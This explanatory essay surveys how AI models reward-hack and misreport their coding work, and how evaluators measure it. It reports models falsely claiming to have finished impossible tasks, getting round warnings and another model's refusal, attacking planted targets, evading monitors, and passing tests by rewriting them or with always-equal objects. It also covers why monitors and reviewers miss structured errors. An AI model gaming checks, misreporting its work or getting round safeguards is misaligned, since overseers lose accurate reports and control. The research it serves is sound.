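Apollo Research, an outside group that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI systems, gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task and recorded how often it lied about having completed it. According to a summary in OpenAI's system card, *GPT-5.5*, the model lied in 29 percent of samples, compared with 7 percent for GPT-5.4 and 10 percent for GPT-5.3 Codex. The summary doesn't give the number of samples or the wording of the task. GPT-5.5 showed no deceptive actions in any of Apollo's other tests of covert behaviour. However, *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops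 leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles* reports that OpenAI saw a pattern similar to the result on the impossible task when it monitored its coding agents in use.

These two figures come from different tasks and count different acts, so they don't show that Claude is less honest than GPT. A model can tamper with a test and admit it, or leave the tests alone and falsely claim that they passed. Both evaluations used only impossible tasks, so neither figure measures how often a model cheats on a task it could solve.

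OpenAI's next model did worse in one respect. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that it was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) then reports large improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol, a model in the GPT-5.6 series. The comparisons below are all at the models' maximum reasoning effort, without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for users:

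| Situation | What OpenAI counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very hard hacking exercise, with a second copy of the prize planted in the evaluation's own machinery | Substantial attacks on the planted copy | 55.4% | 0% |
| A warning or access error during office work | Attempts to get round it | 64% | 19% |
| A second model has blocked a command as unsafe | Attempts to get round the refusal | 5% | 0% |
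| Coding tasks chosen to tempt the model into dishonesty | Misleading final reports | 4 times Astra's rate | – |
| A task that needs a search tool, with the tool missing | Failures to mention that it was missing | 10 times Astra's rate | – |

Astra solved the hacking exercise honestly in 1.3 percent of attempts, so its zero in the first row mostly reflects attempts that failed without cheating. OpenAI notes that the exercise had only two planted targets and provides little evidence about other tasks.

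A LessWrong essay, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, disputes OpenAI's reading of these tests. One of its complaints concerns "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. According to the essay, the card compares the two models' rates of metagaming on only three evaluations, and Sol metagames more often on two of them.

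Anthropic's models have also improved, on a different measure. Digital Applied (2026), citing the system card for Claude Fable 5, reports that the model gave dishonest summaries of code in 4.6 percent of cases, against 65.2 percent for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. In their developers' own tests, some of the newest models make far fewer false claims than the models they were compared with.

### Getting caught and getting believed

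Most of the system-card figures record either open cheating, such as tampering with a test, or false claims about what the model did. An evaluator can often establish both from files and logs, without judging the quality of the work. For example, any claim to have completed an impossible task is false. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but they worry that on harder tasks, training on human approval may leave mainly the errors that reviewers miss.

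A false claim might convince a busy user, but none of these figures measures whether anyone believed one. Wen and colleagues did measure belief, which required problems with known answers and people who had to judge without seeing those answers. Rajan's audit of bug fixes is similar, but there a test suite, rather than a person, accepted the bad work.

Even cheating that evaluators catch can make a model's ability hard to measure. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. Counting cheats as successes rather than failures raises the estimate. METR did not consider the figures robust. Any cheat that METR failed to notice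 would count as a success under every scoring method, so even the lowest figure could be too high.

### Why counts of caught hacks say little about the rest

Suppose a company monitors 10,000 coding attempts and catches 50 hacks. It can't tell from that count how many it missed. If its monitor catches 90 percent of hacks, there were about 56 and it missed about six. If the monitor catches 5 percent, there were 1,000 and it missed 950.

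Planting known hacks and counting how many the monitor finds would measure its catch rate only for hacks like the planted ones. A monitor that finds nearly every rigged test may still find very few disguised hacks.

A fall in flagged misbehaviour is ambiguous for the same reason. OpenAI simulated Astra's deployment on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks and found about 53 percent fewer flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour than with GPT-5.6 Sol. It identified misbehaviour by judging the models' chains of thought, and according to the same system card, Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Some of the fall could therefore come from less revealing reasoning. The planted-copy test counts attacks, and Astra made none, so less revealing reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole fall.

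None of this is evidence that many uncaught hacks exist. A model that openly rigs tests on impossible tasks may not be able to hide its cheating, and may not cheat when it could do the work honestly. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to. This shows that a monitor can miss the model's misbehaviour, but it doesn't measure how often the model misbehaves unseen and unprompted.

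To estimate how many hacks went uncaught, someone has to take a random sample of the work that passed and use a slower method to check whether it was right. Wen and colleagues could do this because their problems came with answers, and Rajan could because each bug had a reference fix. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with research judgements that have no known answers, such as whether an experiment shows that a model is safe. Experts asked to supply those answers may miss the same errors as the reviewers who approved the work.

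## Why are structured errors harder to rule out than random ones?

A team that can't check everything a model produces can still add reviewers, run more tests or audit a sample. These methods work well against *random errors*, which occur independently of what the checker can see. They can fail almost completely against *structured errors*, which selection or design has concentrated where the checker misses them. Disguised reward hacks are structured errors, because training reinforces the wrong answers that the checker accepts and suppresses the ones it rejects.

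### Adding more reviewers

Imagine that five people review each program and the majority decides whether to accept it. Each reviewer gives the wrong verdict 10 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong only when three, four or five of them are wrong:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001 ≈ 0.86 percent

So five fairly unreliable reviewers make a reliable panel when their errors are independent. Suppose instead that none of the five knows about century leap years, and that 10 percent of the programs they see get those years wrong but have no other errors. Each reviewer is still wrong 10 percent of the time, but they are all wrong about the same programs, so the panel is wrong 10 percent of the time too. A hundred reviewers with the same gap in their knowledge would do no better.

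Even the panel's 10 percent error rate holds only while the mix of programs stays the same. If training rewards a model when the panel approves its programs, and programs with the leap-year mistake are easier to write than correct ones, the model will write more programs with the mistake. The panel's error rate can then approach 100 percent, although the reviewers are as careful as before.

AI reviewers seem to share many of their blind spots. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers, cites a finding that nine leading AI judges are together worth only about two independent votes. If nine judges erred independently, each 10 percent of the time, the majority would be wrong in about 0.09 percent of cases. With only two judges, neither can outvote the other when one is wrong.

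### Reliability and security

Alignment researchers treat random and structured errors as separate problems. *Reliability amplification* takes an AI system that has a small chance of failing on any input and tries to build a more reliable system from copies of it. This matters because failures add up in long tasks. A task that needs ten sound decisions, each with a 1 percent chance of failure, goes wrong almost 10 percent of the time.

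The proposed remedy is to run three copies, which discuss the decision, each suggest an action, and then vote. If sound copies can recognise good suggestions, the group fails only when at least two fail at once. If each copy fails 1 percent of the time, the group fails about 0.03 percent of the time, and repeating the procedure lowers that rate further.

Voting among copies does not always reduce random errors. If the copies pick at random from 99 good answers and one bad one, and cannot tell them apart, voting leaves the failure rate at 1 percent. A faulty copy that is much cleverer than the others could also persuade them to agree with it.

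*Security amplification* deals with inputs that make the system fail almost every time. Suppose an odd phrase makes each copy misbehave 90 percent of the time. A majority of the three copies then misbehaves 97 percent of the time, so voting makes the problem worse. The phrase may be so rare that it doesn't visibly affect the average failure rate. Researchers therefore measure security by how hard it is to find a bad input, and aim to multiply that difficulty at every step. One proposal breaks each input into pieces so that no copy reads the whole phrase, but its inventor later concluded that this can't work on its own.

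A reviewer's blind spot is a security problem because training a model for the reviewer's approval is a way of searching for inputs that exploit it. A program with a leap-year mistake that the reviewer misses is one such input.

### What 3,000 clean tests establish

If a system fails on a proportion *p* of inputs, the chance that it passes all of 3,000 random tests is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 0.1 percent. A tester who sees no failures can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent, provided future inputs come from the same source as the tests.

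Random tests can miss a rare error that a longer search would find. A function that fails on one input in 10,000 has a 74 percent chance of passing 3,000 random tests, but someone who tries 100,000 random inputs has a 99.995 percent chance of finding at least one that makes it fail. The same holds when the system under test is a checker and the inputs are a model's wrong answers. A checker that has rejected 3,000 random wrong answers may still accept the one a model learns to give during training.

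*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly training or search selects for a high score, and increasing it produces more false passes. Gupta and Joshi describe an automated attacker that searched for wrong patches able to pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. It found one for 18.4 percent of the sampled tasks in a single attempt, and for 28.5 percent when it could keep trying.

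High average skill doesn't rule out structured errors. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research non-profit FAR.AI, describes an attack on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. Researchers trained an opponent to beat it, using less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97 percent of its games against a superhuman version of the program.

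### The geometry of an aimed change

A linear score is a simple example of how much aiming a change to the input can matter. It multiplies each of the *d* numbers in an input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The weights form a vector **w** in *d*-dimensional space. Moving the input a distance of 1 in the direction of **w** raises the score by the vector's length, |**w**|, which is the most that any move of distance 1 can raise it.

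A random move of the same length is mostly perpendicular to **w**. Its squared components along any *d* perpendicular directions add up to 1, and all directions are equally likely, so each squared component averages 1/*d*. The random move therefore typically changes the score by |**w**|/√*d*, and the aimed move changes it about √*d* times as much. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so the factor is about 55.

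Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved the matching result for programs that classify inputs using linear scores. With high probability, an input moved in a random direction must travel on the order of √*d* times the distance to the nearest misclassified point before its label changes. The result also holds for curved class boundaries if the curvature is small enough, and their experiments on image-recognition networks agreed with it closely.

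They also considered an attacker who can aim only within a random *m*-dimensional slice of the space. The push must then be about √(*d*/*m*) times the minimum. An attacker who controls 1 percent of the dimensions therefore needs a push about ten times the minimum, in any number of dimensions. With a million dimensions, a random push would have to be about a thousand times the minimum, so even partial aiming recovers much of the advantage. A program or an essay isn't a point near a smooth boundary, so the factor of √*d* doesn't carry over literally, but weak optimisation pressure may still do far more than chance.

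#### The connection with ordinary error

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a model, and many researchers were surprised that they lie so close to ordinary inputs. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that ordinary error already explains them.

Ford and colleagues give an example in which random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to all 3,072 numbers in an image. The noisy image typically lies 0.1 × √3072 ≈ 5.54 from the original. Suppose a linear model gets 1 percent of these noisy images wrong. A bell curve has 1 percent of its area beyond 2.33 standard deviations, so the nearest image the model gets wrong lies 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23 from the original, more than 20 times closer than the noisy images. When Ford and colleagues measured real image networks, the distance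 to the nearest error was close to this prediction for most test images. Training on noisy images also made the networks harder to fool with adversarial examples, which are images altered deliberately to cause errors, and training on adversarial examples made the networks better at handling noise.

This makes random testing more useful than the √*d* argument alone implies, since the error rate in noise roughly predicts how near the closest error is. However, after 3,000 noisy images with no mistakes, the error rate could still be 0.1 percent, which in a linear model puts an error 0.31 away. For the nearest error to be at a distance of 1, the error rate in noise would have to be about one in 10²³, which is too low to confirm by testing.

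Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that applies to every model, linear or not. For a given error rate in noise, it sets a maximum, but no minimum, on the distance from the typical noisy image to the nearest error. A model could therefore have a pocket of errors right beside an ordinary image that is too small for any noise test to find.

### When good answers are rare

Selection can fill the accepted work with mistakes even when the checker's errors are random. Take a checker that accepts every good candidate and falsely passes 0.1 percent of the bad ones:

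| Out of 10 million candidates | Half are good | One in 10,000 is good |
|---|---|---|
| Good candidates, all accepted | 5,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Bad candidates accepted | 5,000 | 9,999 |
| Share of accepted candidates that are bad | 0.1% | 91% |

The checker is equally accurate in both columns, but the tasks in the right-hand column are harder. A team running a long search for a rare solution is in that column. A false-pass rate measured on easy tasks is a poor guide to how far to trust a pass on a hard one.

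If the false passes are random, a second independent checker with the same error rate lets through only about ten of the 9,999 bad candidates, cutting the bad share from 91 percent to 1 percent. A second checker with the same blind spot as the first lets all 9,999 through.

The false-pass rate may also change. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a checker that had no reference answer to compare with. As the model producing the answers got stronger, the share of wrong answers the checker rejected fell from 68 to 17 percent. Its false-pass rate therefore rose from 32 to 83 percent, though the checker itself hadn't changed.

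### Low average error and large losses

Some checkers, such as the reward models used in RLHF, give a graded score instead of a pass or fail. Maximising that score can be disastrous even when the checker's average error on the current model's outputs, a natural measure of its accuracy, is tiny.

Suppose the best honest output is worth 1, and the reward model scores every output correctly except one, which is worth 0 but gets a score of 10. If the current model produces that output once in a million attempts, the average error is 10 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.00001. A new model that maximises the score will produce it every time, and so achieve a true value of 0 instead of 1. This shortfall from the best achievable value is called *regret*. If the bad output were a thousand times rarer, the average error would be a thousand times smaller, but the regret would still be 1.

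Low average error does limit regret if every possible output could appear in the test. Suppose each output has at least a probability *p* of appearing, and the average error is *e*. Then the error on any single output is at most *e*/*p*. The maximiser's regret is at most the amount by which it overrates its choice plus the amount by which it underrates the best output, so it cannot exceed 2*e*/*p*. If *p* is one in a million, keeping regret below 0.1 requires an average error below one in 20 million. Most long texts that a language model could write have a probability far below one in a million, so the guarantee has little practical use.

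#### A penalty for changing too much

RLHF usually guards against this by adding a penalty to the reward when the model moves away from its starting point, where the reward model's errors are presumably small. The usual measure of this movement is the *KL divergence*, Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), where P(x) is the trained model's probability of producing output x and Q(x) is the starting model's. It is large when the trained model often produces outputs that the starting model almost never would.

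In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the output's true value and X is the error. They find that whether this penalty helps depends on whether the error is *heavy-tailed*, which roughly means that huge errors are rare but much more common than they would be if their probability fell exponentially with size.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. If the true value is light-tailed, its average under such a policy ends up no higher than under the starting model. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

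In a hypothetical case, a policy copies the starting model 9,999 times in 10,000 and otherwise produces an output that the reward model overrates by a million points. The average reward rises by 100, and almost nothing else changes. The KL penalty is about α log(α/q), where α is how often the new policy produces such outputs (one in 10,000) and q is how often the starting model did.

- With a heavy tail, where the share of outputs with an error above x falls as 1/x³, q is one in 10¹⁸ and the divergence is about 0.003.
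- With an exponential tail, q is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ and the divergence is about 100.

Their positive theorem needs more assumptions. The error and the true value must both be light-tailed and independent of each other, the true value must have no upper limit, and the reward must have a continuous distribution. Under these assumptions, the best policy's true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens. For example, if the error and the true value follow independent bell curves of equal width, both centred on zero, then on average half of any high score comes from true value, so selecting for the score still selects for value.

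The assumption most likely to fail is that the reward model's errors are independent of true quality, and according to Kwa and colleagues, it seems to fail in practice. They give a counterexample in which the reward model is right on average at every level of quality, but its scores are noisy for middling outputs and exact for all others. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling outputs whose errors happen to raise their scores. The true value of the outputs selected therefore stays within the middling range, however high the score threshold is set.

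They also tested two open reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They searched for text that one of the models would overrate. A policy that used the best text they found 1 percent of the time would have had a KL divergence of 13.35 and gained only 0.026 in average reward. They couldn't search every possible text, so this doesn't rule out a heavy tail. Earlier work had nonetheless found that optimising hard against small reward models makes outputs worse, and they suspect that dependence between error and value is the reason.

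The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad policies with a small KL divergence exist, but training may not find them. The theorem can't apply to a pass-or-fail reward, because that reward never exceeds 1. It therefore doesn't cover coding models trained on tests, though these models can still learn to produce false passes.

### Errors that training can learn to trigger

Random errors in a pass-or-fail checker don't change the direction of learning unless they are very common. If a checker passes 20 percent of wrong answers and fails 20 percent of right ones, right answers get an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.2. The gap of 0.6 still pushes the model towards right answers, but more slowly than a gap of 1 would. In general, the gap is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. If the gap is zero, the model can't learn from the reward which answers are right, and if it is negative, training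 rewards wrong answers more than right ones.

Models can tolerate a surprising amount of this noise. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40 percent of the questions, and the model still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on a maths benchmark, compared with 75.9 percent under correct rewards. The theory doesn't explain every result, since another model collapsed when only 30 percent of rewards were reversed.

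Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and structured errors directly. They trained two language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can check every answer exactly, and then broke the checker in different ways:

| How the checker went wrong | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reversed some verdicts at random | Slower progress, usually to a similar level |
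| Failed right answers that used a common formatting mark | Slower progress to a similar level |
| Passed wrong answers that were close to the right one | Stalled below the normal level |
| Passed anything containing "Certainly" | Stalled at 64.3% |
| Passed anything containing "python" | Collapsed to 0.6% |

With a correct checker, the model reached 85.6 percent accuracy. When the checker wrongly failed answers in a particular format, the model learned to avoid that format, so the errors did little lasting harm. Wrongly passing answers was worse because the model could learn to trigger the mistake. When the checker counted near misses as right, it was passing almost every wrong answer by about step 50, so the model could learn almost nothing more from training.

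The two keywords had different effects because training reinforced each keyword together with the behaviour that accompanied it. A model that opens with "Certainly" can still do the sum correctly, but one that mentions "python" tends to write some code and then invent its output. In one case it gave −33.054 for the sum above, when the answer is 79.637.

The checker's initial error rate didn't predict collapse, which could happen even when the rate of false passes was very low at the start. A checker whose errors fell unevenly around the right answer caused a collapse, while one with evenly spread errors caused only a stall, despite its higher error rate. Gupta and Joshi attribute the results of these experiments to how often the model produced the trigger at the start, multiplied by how much reward it gained from doing so. A trigger that worked only half the time earned too little reward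 for the model to exploit it.

Checkers that nobody has deliberately broken can fail in the same way. Gupta and Joshi describe a run with an AI judge that gave too much credit for the openings of reasoned answers. By the end, 94 percent of the model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, 5 of 10 training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. These hacks are structured, but anyone reading the outputs would notice them. They show that training finds bad outputs that a checker accepts, but not how often it finds ones that human reviewers would accept too.

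### What survives review

People share some blind spots, so Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute worry that training on human approval will leave mainly the errors reviewers miss. They are considering a plan for AI agents to do more and more of the research into whether the next generation of AI is safe. Even if the agents don't sabotage the work, people would be training them on approval that is systematically wrong on some questions.

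A toy calculation shows how this selection could work. At first, 80 percent of an agent's reports are correct, 10 percent contain an obvious error and 10 percent contain a subtle one. Reviewers approve all correct reports, 10 percent of those with obvious errors and 90 percent of those with subtle ones. In each round of training, the share of each kind of report changes in proportion to its approval rate.

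| | Before training | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with an error | 20% | 8.4% |
| Reports in which reviewers find an error | 10% | 0.8% |
| Share of errors that reviewers miss | 50% | 90% |

The agent makes fewer than half as many errors as before, but reviewers see errors fall by more than 90 percent and would conclude that it is far more reliable than it is. In this model, training never makes subtle errors more common than they were at the start. It could if reviewers also rejected correct reports that looked strange to them, because they might then approve familiar-looking mistakes more often than correct reports.

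Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons why AI errors may be harder to spot than human ones. An agent may make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. In one of their examples, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents that share training data and internal parameters are also likely to make the same mistakes, which makes their combined findings less reliable.

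Suppose ten papers each report that a model is safe, and each had a 20 percent chance of reporting this even if the model were dangerous. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten would wrongly report a dangerous model as safe is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if all ten rest on the same assumption, which has a 5 percent chance of being false, and all would report that the model is safe if the assumption were false, that chance is at least 5 percent. The overall assessment could therefore be badly overconfident even if every paper is sound on its own terms.

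Human science has had shared blind spots too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues think AI safety researchers are less able to correct their mistakes this way, because the experiment that reveals a mistake may be the release of a dangerous system. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author, has suggested elsewhere that methods such as debate between AI systems might withstand some kinds of systematic human error.

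Their argument is strongest for questions that nobody can settle by experiment, and they don't estimate how large the effect is. People also write papers to please reviewers, so the comparison with human research depends on how much more strongly training rewards this than a research career does. The toy calculation assumes that reviewers never learn. A team that later discovered a few of the subtle errors could teach its reviewers to look for them, but this wouldn't help with the errors it hadn't discovered.

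### Using a detector in training

A *detector* is a method, separate from the checker, for flagging reward hacks. If a team uses one in training and takes away the reward whenever it flags something, the training objective becomes passing the tests without setting off the detector. A hack that the detector misses scores as well as honest work, and the arithmetic for the reviewers applies to the detector too.

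Penalising detected hacks might still teach a model to stop hacking. If the model can find the honest solution and undetected hacks are hard to find, solving the task honestly is the easier way to score well. But if the honest solution is out of reach, only hacks can score, and the penalty favours those the detector misses. The number of flags falls in both cases, so the team can't tell from the detector which has happened.

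The FAR.AI essay draws this distinction for AI "helpers" in general. When a helper supplies the training signal, exploiting it is part of what the main system is trained to do. A helper used only for evaluation creates no direct incentive to exploit it, so the essay rates tools for auditing a model as less risky than reward models. It adds that there is still some pressure, for example when developers use the helper's results to decide whether to abandon a training run or change its settings.

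A detector that misses few hacks can still clear many hacking models. Suppose a team trains 100 versions of a model with different settings, 95 of them hack, and the detector misses a tenth of those. On average, it clears 9.5 hacking versions along with the five honest ones. If the team releases one of the cleared versions, it will release a hacking one about two times in three, even though it never trained any version against the detector.

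### When random-error reasoning is sound

The statistics hold when chance determines which errors turn up in a check. Passing 3,000 tests without an error supports the 0.1 percent bound for a finished model if the tests come from the same source as its future inputs and nobody used them to train or choose it. Adding reviewers helps to the extent that their mistakes are independent. A team can measure this by giving the reviewers the same known errors and counting how often they miss the same ones. As with planted hacks, the result applies only to errors of that kind.

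A team can also check a random sample of accepted work with a slower method. If it finds nothing wrong in 300 items, it can be 95 percent confident that the slower method would reject less than about 1 percent of the accepted work. This holds even if optimisation produced every error, because the randomness comes from the team's sampling and the optimiser had no information about which items would be drawn. If the team trains the model further on the results, it needs a fresh sample, and the slower method is now part of the training objective.

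In a few cases, a random check can catch any error. Suppose a program claims that a large table of numbers **C** is the product of two others, **A** and **B**, and recomputing the product would take too long. The team can flip coins to make a column **r** of zeros and ones, then compare **A**(**Br**) with **Cr**, which is much faster. If **C** has a wrong entry, one of the coins decides whether that entry is multiplied by zero or one. Whatever the other coins show, at most one of that coin's two results can hide the error in the wrong entry's row. Each comparison therefore exposes a wrong table at least half the time, and the probability that a wrong table survives 20 comparisons with fresh coins is below one in a million. This holds however cleverly someone chose the error, as long as they chose it before the coins were flipped.

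That guarantee depends on an exact definition of a correct answer and a quick way to test it, which exist for multiplication but not for a claim that an experiment shows a model to be safe.

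## Can testing the output reveal the hack?

Even for ordinary programs, a team can get some of the protection of a random check by hiding some of its tests from the model. It can also set tasks that have no honest solution, plant loopholes and see whether the model uses them, or have another AI read the finished work.

### Tests the model never saw

A *held-out test* is one that the model never sees and that doesn't count towards its training score. A program that only stores the answers to the visible tests will usually fail it. In *hacktrace* (2026), seven of ten training runs under one setting ended in hacking. The models from those seven runs passed the visible tests 90 to 100 percent of the time, but the full set only 1.7 percent of the time.

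Held-out tests help only if they cover cases that the program gets wrong. The day-counting function that treats every fourth year as a leap year will pass any number of held-out tests with dates from the same recent decades as the visible tests. If the pairs of dates are chosen uniformly at random from 1801 to 2199, each test has about a 62 percent chance of exposing the error.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses held-out tests that deliberately differ from the visible ones. The visible tests for a database might check selecting, joining and grouping separately, while the held-out tests use all three in one query. On 30 large programming tasks, AI agents scored close to full marks on the visible tests and often much lower on the held-out tests. Asked for a compiler, one agent wrote 2,900 lines of code built around a table of memorised test inputs.

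Zhao and colleagues treat the gap between the two scores as a measure of reward hacking. That is fair for the compiler, but an honest programmer can also produce a gap by getting each feature working and failing to combine them. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if many of them couldn't do the job. *Countdown-Code* likewise says that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not in itself evidence of a hack.

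Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, checked by hand what held-out tests catch. They gave three coding agents 154 hard competition problems and held back up to ten tests from each. Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one:

- Seven were reward hacks.
- Three were rough shortcuts that work on many inputs without solving the problem. A typical shortcut of this kind solves small inputs by trying every possibility and returns 0 for all large ones.
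- Four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case.

Three other shortcuts passed every test, visible and held-out, because the tests for that problem covered too little.

Even professional test suites have such gaps. AtCoder is a programming contest site that judges entries with hidden tests. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, had AI agents write harder tests for 106 of its problems and ran them on 20,375 programs the site had accepted. They counted a program as wrong only if it disagreed with a consensus of independently written solutions on an input the problem allows. One agent's tests exposed 589 wrong programs (2.9 percent), and five agents' tests together exposed 906 (4.4 percent). People wrote these programs, presumably trying to solve the problem, so the share of wrong programs could be higher for a model trained to pass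 the same tests.

Having AI write more tests can also create false alarms. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), four coding agents wrote checks from a plain-language description of what a program should do. Their checks missed a violation on 18 to 35 percent of the tasks and rejected a correct program on 15 to 27 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of catching violations was eight percentage points higher than GLM-5.3's, but its false-alarm rate was also eight points higher.

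### Tasks with no honest solution

With ordinary tasks, someone has to judge which passes are honest. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes the need for that judgement by making an honest pass impossible. It changes the tests of existing coding tasks so that they contradict the written description. For example, a test that expected a count of 2 might now expect 3. In a second version, the tests require both answers at once. The instructions tell the model to follow the description if the tests conflict with it, so a model whose program passes has broken the instructions.

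An honest solution might still happen to pass an altered test. For the tasks based on bugs in real software, Zhong and colleagues therefore ran the original fix and an empty fix against the new tests, and discarded any task that either one passed. They couldn't do this for the short competition problems, which came without standard solutions.

Models passed the impossible tests in several ways. Some rewrote the tests, and others added a special case for the one altered input. Some returned an object that counted as equal to anything. Others counted how many times the test had called the function and gave a different answer on the second call.

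A pass shows that the model put the tests ahead of the description on that task, but it's less clear what this implies about other tasks. Gabor and colleagues point out that correcting a faulty test is arguably what a developer would want, even though the instructions forbid it. Cheating also depends heavily on the prompt's wording. A stricter prompt cut one model's cheating rate from 92 to 1 percent on the self-contradictory competition problems.

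Models may also cheat far less when they can succeed honestly. In Gabor and colleagues' experiment, the three agents hard-coded answers on at most 2.1 percent of the 145 problems with sound tests. The agents hard-coded answers 22 to 44 percent of the time on the nine problems whose tests were faulty or rejected some correct answers. Nine problems are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the difference is large.

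### Planted loopholes

A team can also leave a known weakness in the checker and watch for models that use it. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI, describes a set of about 750 coding problems that the group built for this purpose. The problems cover 26 kinds of loophole, each with its own faulty checker. One checker accepts any program that contains a particular phrase in a comment. Another computes the expected answer only after the program has run, so the program can change the question to one it has the answer to. A program counts as a hack if it passes the faulty checker but fails a secure one.

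EleutherAI suggests mixing easily hacked problems, or "canaries", into evaluations to give early warning that a model has started to exploit loopholes. It lists this as an idea to test, and its first results show one difficulty. After training on some kinds of hack, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 percent of the hacks of unfamiliar kinds when told to look for them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still hacked in about 25 percent of cases, but Qwen did so in under 5 percent. A model that leaves a canary alone may therefore still be able to exploit it, and could start doing so after a change in its training or instructions.

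Canaries can also give false warnings. In EleutherAI's reinforcement learning runs, many apparent hacks were genuine attempts to solve the task that were faulty but passed because the checker had too few tests.

### Estimating hacks too rare to see

Early in training, a model may hack too rarely for any practical number of trials to show it. EleutherAI tried to estimate such rates with *importance sampling*, which means making a rare event occur far more often than it naturally would, then correcting the estimate for this. The researchers assumed that a reasoning model will usually think about a hack before carrying it out, so they wrote the first few words of the model's reasoning, choosing words that point towards a hack, and let the model continue.

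They can then measure how likely the model was to write those words itself and how often a hack follows them. Suppose an opening has a probability of one in a million and leads to a hack 40 percent of the time. The probability of a hack by this route is then 0.000001 × 0.4, or 4 in 10 million. Other routes can only add to this, so it is a lower bound on the total probability of a hack. Direct sampling would produce a hack by this route about once in 2.5 million runs, whereas a few dozen runs from the chosen opening give a rough estimate of the 40 percent.

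With many different openings, the estimate is

(1/m) × Σ Eᵢ × p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)

where m is the number of runs and yᵢ is the opening used in run i. Eᵢ is 1 if the run ends in a hack and 0 otherwise. p(yᵢ) is the probability that the model under study would write the opening, and q(yᵢ) is the probability that the source of the openings would. If the source writes the opening above 1 percent of the time, each hack that follows it counts as only 0.000001/0.01, or one ten-thousandth of a hack. The average is 0.01 × 0.4 × 0.0001, which is again 4 in 10 million.

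The openings need to be something the model might plausibly write, so EleutherAI trained a copy of the model to produce hacks without reasoning, then let the copy reason and used its first words as the openings. After five of these words, the original model hacked 4.1 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent after five words written by a Claude model.

To test the estimates, EleutherAI trained GPT-OSS 20B on examples of hacks and compared the estimates with rates measured directly at several points in training:

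| Checkpoint | Estimated hack rate | Measured hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

The first two estimates are about 100,000 times too low. The formula is correct on average, but a limited sample tends to miss the openings that contribute most. Most early hacks seem to have been accidents. At checkpoint 15, about 63 percent of them followed reasoning that contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass", so openings about cheating didn't cover the usual way the model arrived at a hack. By checkpoint 44, that share had fallen to 17 percent. The last estimate is above 100 percent, which is impossible for a probability and shows how noisy the method is.

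A low estimate therefore can't establish that hacking is rare, but a rising one may still be a useful warning. EleutherAI studied 16 combinations of a model and a type of loophole, and used how quickly the estimate rose over the first few checkpoints to predict whether the hack rate would ever exceed 10 percent. Given one combination that did and one that didn't, the prediction ranked them correctly 90 percent of the time, and 100 percent with one more checkpoint.

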